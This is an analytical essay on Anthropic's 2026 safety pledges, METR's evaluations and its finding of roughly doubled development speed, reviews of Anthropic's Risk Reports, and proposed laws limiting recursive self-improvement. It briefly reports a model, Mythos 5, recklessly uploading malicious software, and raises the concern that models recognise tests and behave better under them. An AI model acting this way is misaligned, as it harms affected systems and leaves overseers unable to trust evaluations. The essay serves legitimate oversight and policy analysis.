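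Amodei's essay comes closer to requiring tests before release. As part of pacing, he wanted outsiders to confirm that each company had spent long enough on safety, and that check would make little sense after customers have the model. But that was a general aim. For Anthropic, he committed only to letting evaluators in. He did not promise to hold a model back until they had finished, or to do anything in particular if they objected.

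### The tests of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, was Anthropic's first new model after the essay. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) points this out, and its next sentence is about tests before release by external evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design. Readers might well conclude that the essay led to the tests.

The dates suggest that the pledges did not lead to METR's access. METR (2026) had API access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the model's release, so its access began no later than 8 September, four days before Amodei published the essay. METR had also tested earlier models in much the same way. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found them too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic supplied much more of its own information for the test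 of Mythos 5.1, which METR (2026) summarised on 1 September.

In November, METR (2026) published a summary of its test of Claude Mythos 5.2. The observations date from 23 September, after the essay but six days before the Accord.

| Model | METR's summary published | What METR worked from |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | API access, 38 hard software tasks and an open-ended research task, a little information from Anthropic |
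| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, ten business days of API access |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Ten business days of API access, five tasks |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | API access, a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher |

The biggest change in the table comes between June and the start of September, before either pledge. None of these tests is evidence that the Accord works, because METR had observed all four models before anyone signed it. The last test was of Mythos 5.2, not Claude Fable 5.2, which belongs to the same generation, so it does not count as a separate test of Fable.

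METR's pre-release tests of Opus 5.5 examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. One task was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR expressly did not assess the model's alignment, and did not set out to check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies.

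Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports the company's determination that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that external testing, the kind of evidence METR provides, "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may be true, but findings can be consistent with a claim without confirming it. The alignment results in Anthropic's launch announcement, including the best score of any model so far on its automated audit, came from tests that Anthropic ran itself. It had extended them to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, a sensible response to what went wrong in the summer. For the purposes of Amodei's essay, having an outsider check those new tests would have been more useful than another measurement of research ability.

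METR also had less editorial freedom in these tests than under the October terms. METR drafted the summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic could review and edit them, and METR approved the final versions. All three tests were done under an unpaid agreement for assessing AI research and development, separate from the arrangement Anthropic announced in October. It isn't clear whether summaries of future tests will follow this older practice. They should not, since the system card is the document most likely to reach people deciding whether to use a new model.

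METR's deeper access did, however, cover Mythos 5.2 before its release. In its assessment of AI-driven research, published on 5 November, METR refers to the version it had tested as "Model 3 Early". The summary of the test came out four days later. METR recommended that readers rely on the assessment for its broader understanding of AI research at Anthropic, because the assessment drew on much more internal information than the test did. METR's staff had therefore studied an unreleased model inside the company building it, much as Amodei had proposed, but no rule had required them to finish before the release.

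### Tests by the US government

The US government's arrangement for testing Claude before release is older than either pledge. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under the agreements, the institute would get access to major new models before and after public release and could suggest safety improvements. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it.

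The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks. Anthropic kept working with it, and in September 2025 described how American and British government testers had looked for ways around Claude's safeguards. How regularly CAISI tests new Claude models now is less clear. In its statement about Opus 5.5's external evaluators, Anthropic names only Frontier Design and METR, but it introduces them with the word "including", so there may have been others.

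Government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and of hostile states' hacking methods, which METR cannot. But under a voluntary agreement, they have no more power than METR to stop a release.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 is another possible basis for government testing. It predates Amodei's essay by more than three months, so any tests under it would not result from the pledges. An executive order can direct a federal agency to offer tests, or to buy only models that have passed them, but it cannot authorize the agency to block a private company's product unless an existing law provides that power. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. The developers did not have to wait for approval, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

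The US government can stop sales of a model, as it did with Anthropic's best models in June. But that is much more disruptive than a routine test before release, because customers already depend on the model by the time they lose it.

The table shows the differences. METR's pre-release tests have their own row because they are easy to confuse with its employee-like access.

| Arrangement | Who tests | When | On what authority | Power to delay a release |
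|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord's external auditor or evaluator | An outside organisation chosen by the company | No set time | A voluntary commitment to the White House | None |
| METR's employee-like access | Six METR staff members | Continuously since October 2026 | Amodei's promise and Anthropic's published terms | None announced |
| METR's pre-release tests | METR | Shortly before a release, for about two weeks in two recent cases | An unpaid agreement with Anthropic | None announced |
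| CAISI's voluntary testing | Government scientists | Before and after release, under the 2024 agreement | An agreement with the company | None |
| Any process under the order of 2 June 2026 | A federal agency or testers it appoints | Before release, if the process covers it | The president's instructions to agencies | Only if an existing law provides it |

In the first four arrangements, Anthropic still decides whether to release a model. A tester who found something alarming could tell the company and hope it waits. Anthropic might well wait, as OpenAI did with its Astra model in September. But if METR needed a third week to understand a strange result and a competitor was about to launch, Anthropic could release the model on schedule without breaking either pledge.

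## What METR reported, and whether Anthropic slowed down

On 5 November, almost eight weeks after Amodei called for slower progress, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until the autumn of 2025. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that Anthropic is developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year" despite Amodei's calls to slow down. METR's figure covers the year to October 2026, and about eleven months of that year had passed when Amodei published his essay, so the figure mostly reflects progress before his call and is weak evidence of hypocrisy.

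### How METR measured the acceleration

METR wanted to know how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It had to establish whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup came from AI rather than from other causes, such as more computing power.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the material Anthropic supplied. The list includes measurements from pretraining and from reinforcement learning (a later stage in which a model learns from rewards), the computing power used for training in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also studied staffing data and employee surveys, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal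 systems or unreleased models, so it relied heavily on figures the company had collected.

The published part of the analysis is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so a model gains more from passing tests that most others fail than from passing easy ones. Models can then be compared even if they were not run on the same tests.

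METR found that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. At the newer rate, Anthropic makes nearly two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Bot Mutiny gives the uncertainty around the 1.9 figure and the results of calculating it in other ways.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
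|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's scores on AECI | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only chance variation under one method. The choice of method matters more, and at the low end of METR's range there is hardly any acceleration to explain.

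METR offers two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its old progress look slower than it was and mean that 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the comparison with them hides some real acceleration and 1.4 is too low.

The scores of unreleased models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with the arrival of Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz explains that someone who looked only at public models could argue this. The internal scores also raise the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku model, to about 1.9. An outsider without access could not have learned this.

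The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the rate of progress has doubled, 80% would mean that AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

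METR's findings are better evidence for Amodei's argument than he had offered himself. In September he relied on what OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about their own progress, when both had shares to sell. METR had no such interest, and it ruled out the most obvious competing explanation. METR and Amodei differ a little on timing, since he dated the acceleration to the summer of 2026 and METR's figures show faster progress from the previous autumn.

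According to Mowshowitz, the result also surprised METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's report deserves a little more trust because the result went against its team's expectations.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also warned that the benchmarks are becoming less useful for measuring progress. When the best models get nearly every question right, further improvement barely changes their scores, and estimates of the pace of progress become less reliable.

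### What "twice as quickly" means

The Associated Press's phrase describes how fast a score is growing. It does not mean that Claude is twice as capable as last year, that Anthropic's staff work twice as fast, or that the company releases twice as many models. The score comes mostly from well-specified tasks with clearly right or wrong answers, and METR is uncertain how closely the score tracks ability in messier work.

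"Last year" is also imprecise. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), another version of the story, compares the present pace with the pace "a year ago", but the earlier period in METR's calculation began in March 2024 and lasted nineteen months.

#### Faster research

Researchers have to speed up by much more than a factor of two to double the rate at which models improve. Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She was again giving a personal view, and had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the unredacted version. Her calculation has three steps.

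1. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Growth rates therefore add up. If efficiency used to grow at a rate *a* and training compute at a rate *c*, capability grew at *a* + *c*. To double the total while *c* stays the same, efficiency has to grow at 2*a* + *c*. That is three times its old rate if *a* and *c* were equal, and two and a half times if *a* was twice as large. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
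2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. In a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour when computing power is fixed. Getting 2 to 3 times the output takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Good ideas get harder to find, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. After several months of this, researchers may need about 10 times the labour just to keep up the new pace.

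Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models speed them up by about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because small changes to her assumptions would change her estimate a lot. METR, in its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of this kind.

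In July, Kwa (2026) instead used a figure from Anthropic, which had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, and AI may write longer or worse code. But Kwa calculated that if the code's length and quality had stayed the same, coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed.

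#### More frequent releases

A company can launch models more often without improving them any faster. Epoch found that the best score on its index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A developer that kept to that pace could launch two models a year, each 7 points better than the last, or seven models, each 2 points better. With seven launches, its customers would see a new model every couple of months and might well think that progress had sped up.

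A company can also keep improving its models internally after it stops launching them, so counting launches is a poor way to tell whether it has slowed down.

### Whether the acceleration could feed on itself

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also cites Benjamin Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. Cotra's extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

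Extrapolations like these combine two predictions, which Davidson (2026) separates in *Updates from METR report*. The first is that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research. The second is that, once it can, progress will keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. METR's findings made Davidson much more confident of the first but only moderately more confident of the second.

The second prediction needs a loop in which better models supply more research labour, the labour produces more research, and the research produces better models. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe. He is less sure about the second, because researchers with plenty of labour could still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. Progress has already doubled without hitting that limit, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but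 the limit could still appear later.

His caution seems right. Anthropic was adding both labour and computing power as its progress accelerated, so METR's evidence cannot show how far AI labour would get with the machines the company already has. Cotra's third step points to another obstacle, which is that a company needs more and more research labour just to hold a faster pace. AI may well supply that labour, but nobody has yet measured whether it will do so quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating.

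### The reviews of the August Risk Report

On 5 November, METR also published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The two judgements are compatible because the threshold concerns the pace of progress. A company's progress can accelerate sharply well before any of its models could cause a catastrophe, and the warning is meant to come in that interval. Cotra describes the test in the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July. Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, if the cause is plausibly AI and not extra computing power or other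 inputs.

In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

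The public wording was accurate, but it left out how close the company was and how unsure. Only someone with both versions could have noticed. METR had found a similar fault in February's report, in which Anthropic counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with that report's conclusion too, but said the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. Both errors made the situation look more reassuring than it was, though two examples don't prove a habit.

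By early November, Anthropic was saying in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Six weeks earlier, it had determined that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

That reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR's 1.9 compares recent progress with the average over nineteen months, whereas the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate, which may have been higher. METR's 80% would also fall a little short if AI has to produce the whole doubling. A threshold of exactly 2 is not much use when the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, because Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been met and can defend either answer.

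#### The review of 20 October

Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had reviewed a different section, on the danger of a misaligned model doing serious harm when the stakes are high. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument in eight claims. Three of them are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

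A great deal therefore depends on the claim that nothing so severe has gone unnoticed. Anthropic gives four reasons for it:

- its experience with earlier models;
- experiments with training processes designed to go wrong;
- the particular methods it used to train these models;
- the results of its alignment tests.

It considers two of these, the experiments and the training methods, enough to make hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. If each of the four independently cut the odds to a third, together they would cut them by a factor of 81. If they shared a fault, together they might be little stronger than one alone. Anthropic itself suggests a possible shared fault, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This could make both the earlier and present models look better than they are.

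The section mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a model Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic's checks had missed the recklessness that led Mythos 5 to upload malicious software. That recklessness appeared in one kind of exercise, so the incident doesn't refute the claim about misalignment everywhere, but it makes the alignment tests weaker evidence for that claim.

After Anthropic commented on the review, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved some of their methodology but kept all their conclusions. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the argument, which is not an independent opinion because Anthropic develops Claude.

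### What Anthropic removed

METR released its three publications within sixteen days, all after Anthropic had announced narrow categories for redaction. None of them followed the announced terms.

| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Automated research review, 5 November | Acceleration assessment, 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR worked from | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | The private Risk Report and extensive other data | Internal data and about fifteen interviews |
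| What Anthropic could do | Veto publication or remove any part | Remove any non-public information | Remove any non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Some material; METR describes whatever mattered to its conclusions | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic removed nothing from the review over which it had the most power. This is probably because Jurkovic and colleagues had read one document about safety and could reveal few secrets, whereas the November team had spent eleven weeks with the company's research data. The more an evaluator sees, the more there is to remove, so the amount of redaction is not a good measure of how much a company trusts its evaluator.

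In the acceleration assessment, Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Amodei would have good reason to withhold such information whether he wanted the whole industry to slow down or wanted to stay ahead of OpenAI.

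These redactions do not fit easily into the categories of 15 October. A forecast or an estimate of algorithmic progress matches none of the examples Anthropic gave, although a detailed account of a bottleneck might reveal something about model architecture, which was one of them. Anthropic did not break its new terms, because METR had done this work under the older ones. But the assessment came out three weeks after the announcement, and Anthropic could have chosen to apply the narrower categories.

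The categories it named were only examples, so there may be others. If one covers information that might help a competitor, the next report on research speed will be missing much the same evidence.

METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered one team member a job. That person declined, and a colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed the work.

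Readers can compare the acceleration in AECI that METR reported with Epoch's public index, but they cannot check METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of that acceleration, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. This is unfortunate, since AI's share would determine how much a limit on using AI in research could slow progress.

Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Someone who saw everything might reach a higher or lower estimate. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report, and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material.

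### Whether Anthropic slowed down

Anthropic progressed faster in the year to October 2026 than before, and no published evidence shows that it has slowed since. This doesn't break a promise, because the September essay set no limit on Anthropic's own speed. But most of the evidence covers the months before the essay, so it gives little indication of whether Amodei's call changed anything at Anthropic.

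Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. That week, *The Epoch Brief* gave it a record score of 174 on Epoch AI's index, up from the 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, a 5-point gain would take about four months, and Epoch judged that the new score beat the earlier trend.

However, METR had observed Mythos 5.2, a model of the same generation, by 23 September, eleven days after the essay. Anthropic must have done most of the work on that generation before Amodei called for a slowdown. One high score also doesn't establish a new rate. Epoch's trend follows the best model from any developer, so it doesn't show Anthropic's own pace. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the record about a week later.

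Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's call and Fable 5.2 seven weeks after that. Holding either back would have been a visible gesture, though not necessarily a real slowdown.

Anthropic has reportedly slowed some of its training to make room for safety work. This is the only evidence of the kind of slowing Amodei asked for, and it is significant because delaying training is expensive. How significant depends on how long the delays lasted and how Anthropic used the computing power in the meantime. If it delayed one model for three weeks and used the chips for another, the company as a whole may not have slowed down.

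METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, which would have helped to answer this. Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been harmless. The division is hard to measure because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Still, this was the most relevant figure for judging whether the company was using its time as Amodei had recommended.

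A company can also progress faster than before while going slower than it could. Suppose AI would have raised Anthropic's rate of progress from 1 to 2.5, but extra safety work held it to 2. Anthropic would have given up a third of the possible acceleration, and METR would still have reported that progress had doubled. Altman wants this kind of slowing. Outsiders can't observe it directly, because they would have to know how fast the company could have gone.

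Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

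This fits METR's finding that training compute did not drive the acceleration. It also means that an outsider cannot judge Anthropic's speed from the size of its training runs, because a company could keep every run below a fixed size and still improve its models quickly by finding better methods. Kaplan's claim also affects Cotra's calculation. If efficiency used to grow four times as fast as training compute, it would need to grow only 2.25 times as fast as before to double overall progress. The first estimate of the extra labour would then be about 5 times, near the bottom of her range.

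Computing power still matters. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to try out their ideas. How much a company spends on experiments may therefore be a better guide to its future pace than the size of its largest training run. Few outsiders can see that spending, so it is a natural figure for METR's team to examine.

The best evidence would be a second assessment using the same index and covering the months after October 2026. If Anthropic's rate fell from 1.9 times the old rate to 1.5 times, the company would have slowed down, though its models would still be improving faster than in 2025. METR would also need to find out why the rate fell, because a shortage of chips or ideas could have the same effect even if no one had decided to be more careful.

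## Who should set the rules: from voluntary pledges to law

Anthropic can take back everything it has promised about evaluators and how fast it develops AI. Amodei could end METR's access or bring forward a delayed training run, and nobody outside the company could stop him. Anthropic has already done something like this on a small scale by dropping METR's planned check on how the company divides its computing power.

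A pledge also binds only the companies that make it. Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside the Accord, so a company that keeps its pledge may lose ground to competitors that made none. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic led by three months and delayed each new generation by six weeks while its rivals did not slow down, it would lose its lead after two generations.

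A pledge lets a company start at once. Anthropic published its terms for METR about a month after Amodei's promise, whereas the Illinois audit law, signed in July, requires no audits before 2028. A company can also try an untested rule and change it if it works badly. If the rule works, other companies will find it harder to tell legislators that it is impractical.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of how one company's good practice spreads to others the "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a few people choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

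He admits that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and that the leading company has the most influence over the others but speeds everyone up by being in front.

Mowshowitz worries a little about the method, because candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, leading the other company to overestimate how much recruits care about it. His larger objection is that Anthropic has less reason to be at the front if, as Amodei says, the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz also believes Anthropic's standards are too low for superintelligence, so it wouldn't help enough for everyone to copy them.

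Embedded evaluators are a good test of the theory. On the day of the September essay, Altman promised to match Anthropic, and seventeen days later six companies signed an Accord that Amodei describes as advocating similar steps across the industry. The practice spread very fast, but it became weaker as it did. It is still unclear whether OpenAI has given evaluators the access METR has at Anthropic, and the Accord's signatories need only an auditor.

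Hiring also can't explain why Altman answered within hours. Embarrassment over the Hugging Face attack and pressure from the White House are better explanations, and OpenAI had let METR's investigators in before Amodei wrote anything. Recruits may matter more later, if they ask whether the promise was kept. But they will find it easier to learn whether a company has outside evaluators than whether those evaluators see the raw transcripts.

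### From the June essay to the November essay

Amodei supports legislation as well as the race to the top. For several years Anthropic asked for transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. It supported SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so stricter laws might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks.

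By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, pointed above all to Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities in cybersecurity he considered a danger to banks, infrastructure and national security. He proposed to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft:

- A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
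- The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism.
- The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers would have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

Two weaknesses in this plan became clearer over the following months. A threshold based on training compute misses a model whose abilities come from better methods, as Jared Kaplan's account of recent Claude models has since confirmed. The plan also dealt mainly with models being prepared for customers, and OpenAI's research model was never one of them.

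The November plan deals with both. It applies to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh, and covers training from the start. It also limits speed, which the June plan did not. In June, Amodei wrote that AI might "perhaps relatively soon" look less like an aeroplane and more like weaponizable nuclear material, and would then need harsher rules.

### The five principles

A risk assessment rule would require a company to assess a new frontier model each time it starts training the model or deploying it internally. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security, and the company would also have to disclose serious incidents with the model to the public. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to write down how it would monitor its research model before using it. But the company would still be assessing itself, and Anthropic's August Risk Report showed that an accurate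 statement can leave out a lot.

**Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models. Licensing would let the government decide which evaluators count as independent, a decision the Accord leaves to the company. The government could also block a release, a training run or the internal use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones.

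Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the power to block but expects bitter arguments over its use, because the science of risk assessment can't settle them. That seems likely, and the comparison with aircraft fails here because an inspector can measure a crack in a wing.

Every frontier company would have to give embedded outside evaluators roughly the access METR has at Anthropic. The evaluators would check whether safety practices are adequate as well as whether they operate as described. The Accord covers only the second question. A legal duty would also ease METR's worry about losing access. Congress would still have to decide who chooses the evaluators, because a company that must admit evaluators but can choose them could replace a strict team with a lenient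 one.

**A limit on recursive self-improvement.** Amodei points out that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data, which worries nobody. At the other extreme, each model would build its successor without people intervening or understanding what happened. He calls this "full RSI", thinks AI may soon be capable of it, and wants to stop every company from attempting it.

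Under his method, a company that trains a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. If a company finished such a model on 1 March, for example, a 60-day wait would require its researchers to keep using the previous model for capability work until the end of April. Research would continue, but each improvement would take longer to contribute to the next.

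How much this achieves will depend on the details. If the waiting period starts when training ends, a company might use an unfinished version of the model beforehand, so the law would need to cover unfinished versions too. It would also need to define the baseline for "significantly greater". If the baseline is the best model from any company, only the leader has to wait, and its rivals can catch up. If it is the company's own previous model, every company has to wait, and their order stays much the same.

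Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every incremental improvement from January 2027. In the model, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and it is generous to assume that the wait would apply to every improvement. Lifland calls the proposal a good first step and wants a longer wait.

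**Pacing the frontier.** Developers could not further train or deploy a model that reached certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match. This would make the September essay's checkpoints legally binding, and Cotra's doubts about certifying safety apply here too.

Lifland would instead cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can check a cap by counting chips, without settling any question about alignment. A cap would also slow the search for better methods, which Kaplan credits with most of the recent progress. But a careful company would get the same allowance as a reckless one, and someone would have to separate safety research from the rest, which METR's experience suggests will be hard.

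Twelve days before the essay appeared, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. He warned that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one first. The waiting period addresses part of his complaint because it specifies a number, but the fifth principle does not yet address it.

### What Anthropic has done without a law

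Amodei announced several voluntary steps in the same essay. Parekh reports that he calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists most of them:

- Anthropic has put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then.
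- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work can use it immediately.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. These are programs that detect and block attempts to use a model for harm.
- It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are following, including several of its most senior capability leads.
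- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Parekh adds that Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also already admitted METR's team.

The six-week delay to pretraining made most of the headlines, and Amodei called it "very substantial". He stressed that no security incident had caused it. It is a real sacrifice and partly answers Luria, the analyst who had asked for six months without pretraining. But Lifland's model suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, and the new AI model benefits from them when training starts.

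The 14-day wait attracted less attention but could matter more. Lifland estimates that keeping to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay Anthropic's reaching the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, and it would also give the company practice. Still, 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap to pressure from investors. Amodei's own argument suggests another explanation, that a company waiting 90 days alone could fall behind. The two explanations are hard to separate because investors also don't want the company to fall behind.

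The pause in releases is meant to prevent misuse and does little to slow research. Moving the staff may slow capability work more than any other step, particularly if the senior people don't return, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the loss will affect those teams.

### Who gains from the rules

David Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, believes that Amodei means what he says but objects to the message coming from him. In September, Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He added that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf concluded that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions before his conscience when the two conflict, and that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic.

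Later events have partly supported Karpf's view. Altman said OpenAI would hold off on selling shares that year, while Anthropic went public on 19 November. Amodei published his second essay eleven days later. Anthropic now has many more owners who want it to grow quickly, though as a public benefit corporation it may legally weigh its stated mission against their profits.

Oddly, investors seemed to like the delay. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped, and Parekh puts the rise at about 8% in early trading. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. Investors may have thought that the delay would cost little, or that Anthropic would do well under the rules Amodei was asking for, but one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

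The second possibility is regulatory capture, which David Sacks alleged against the November plan. Trent had made the same charge in September, writing that Anthropic's marketing department "is called 'existential risk'" and that the word *frontier* "functions like a moat". His own account contains some evidence against this. A few days before the September essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Coxon gave up his job over this danger, so he is unlikely to have invented it to sell the product.

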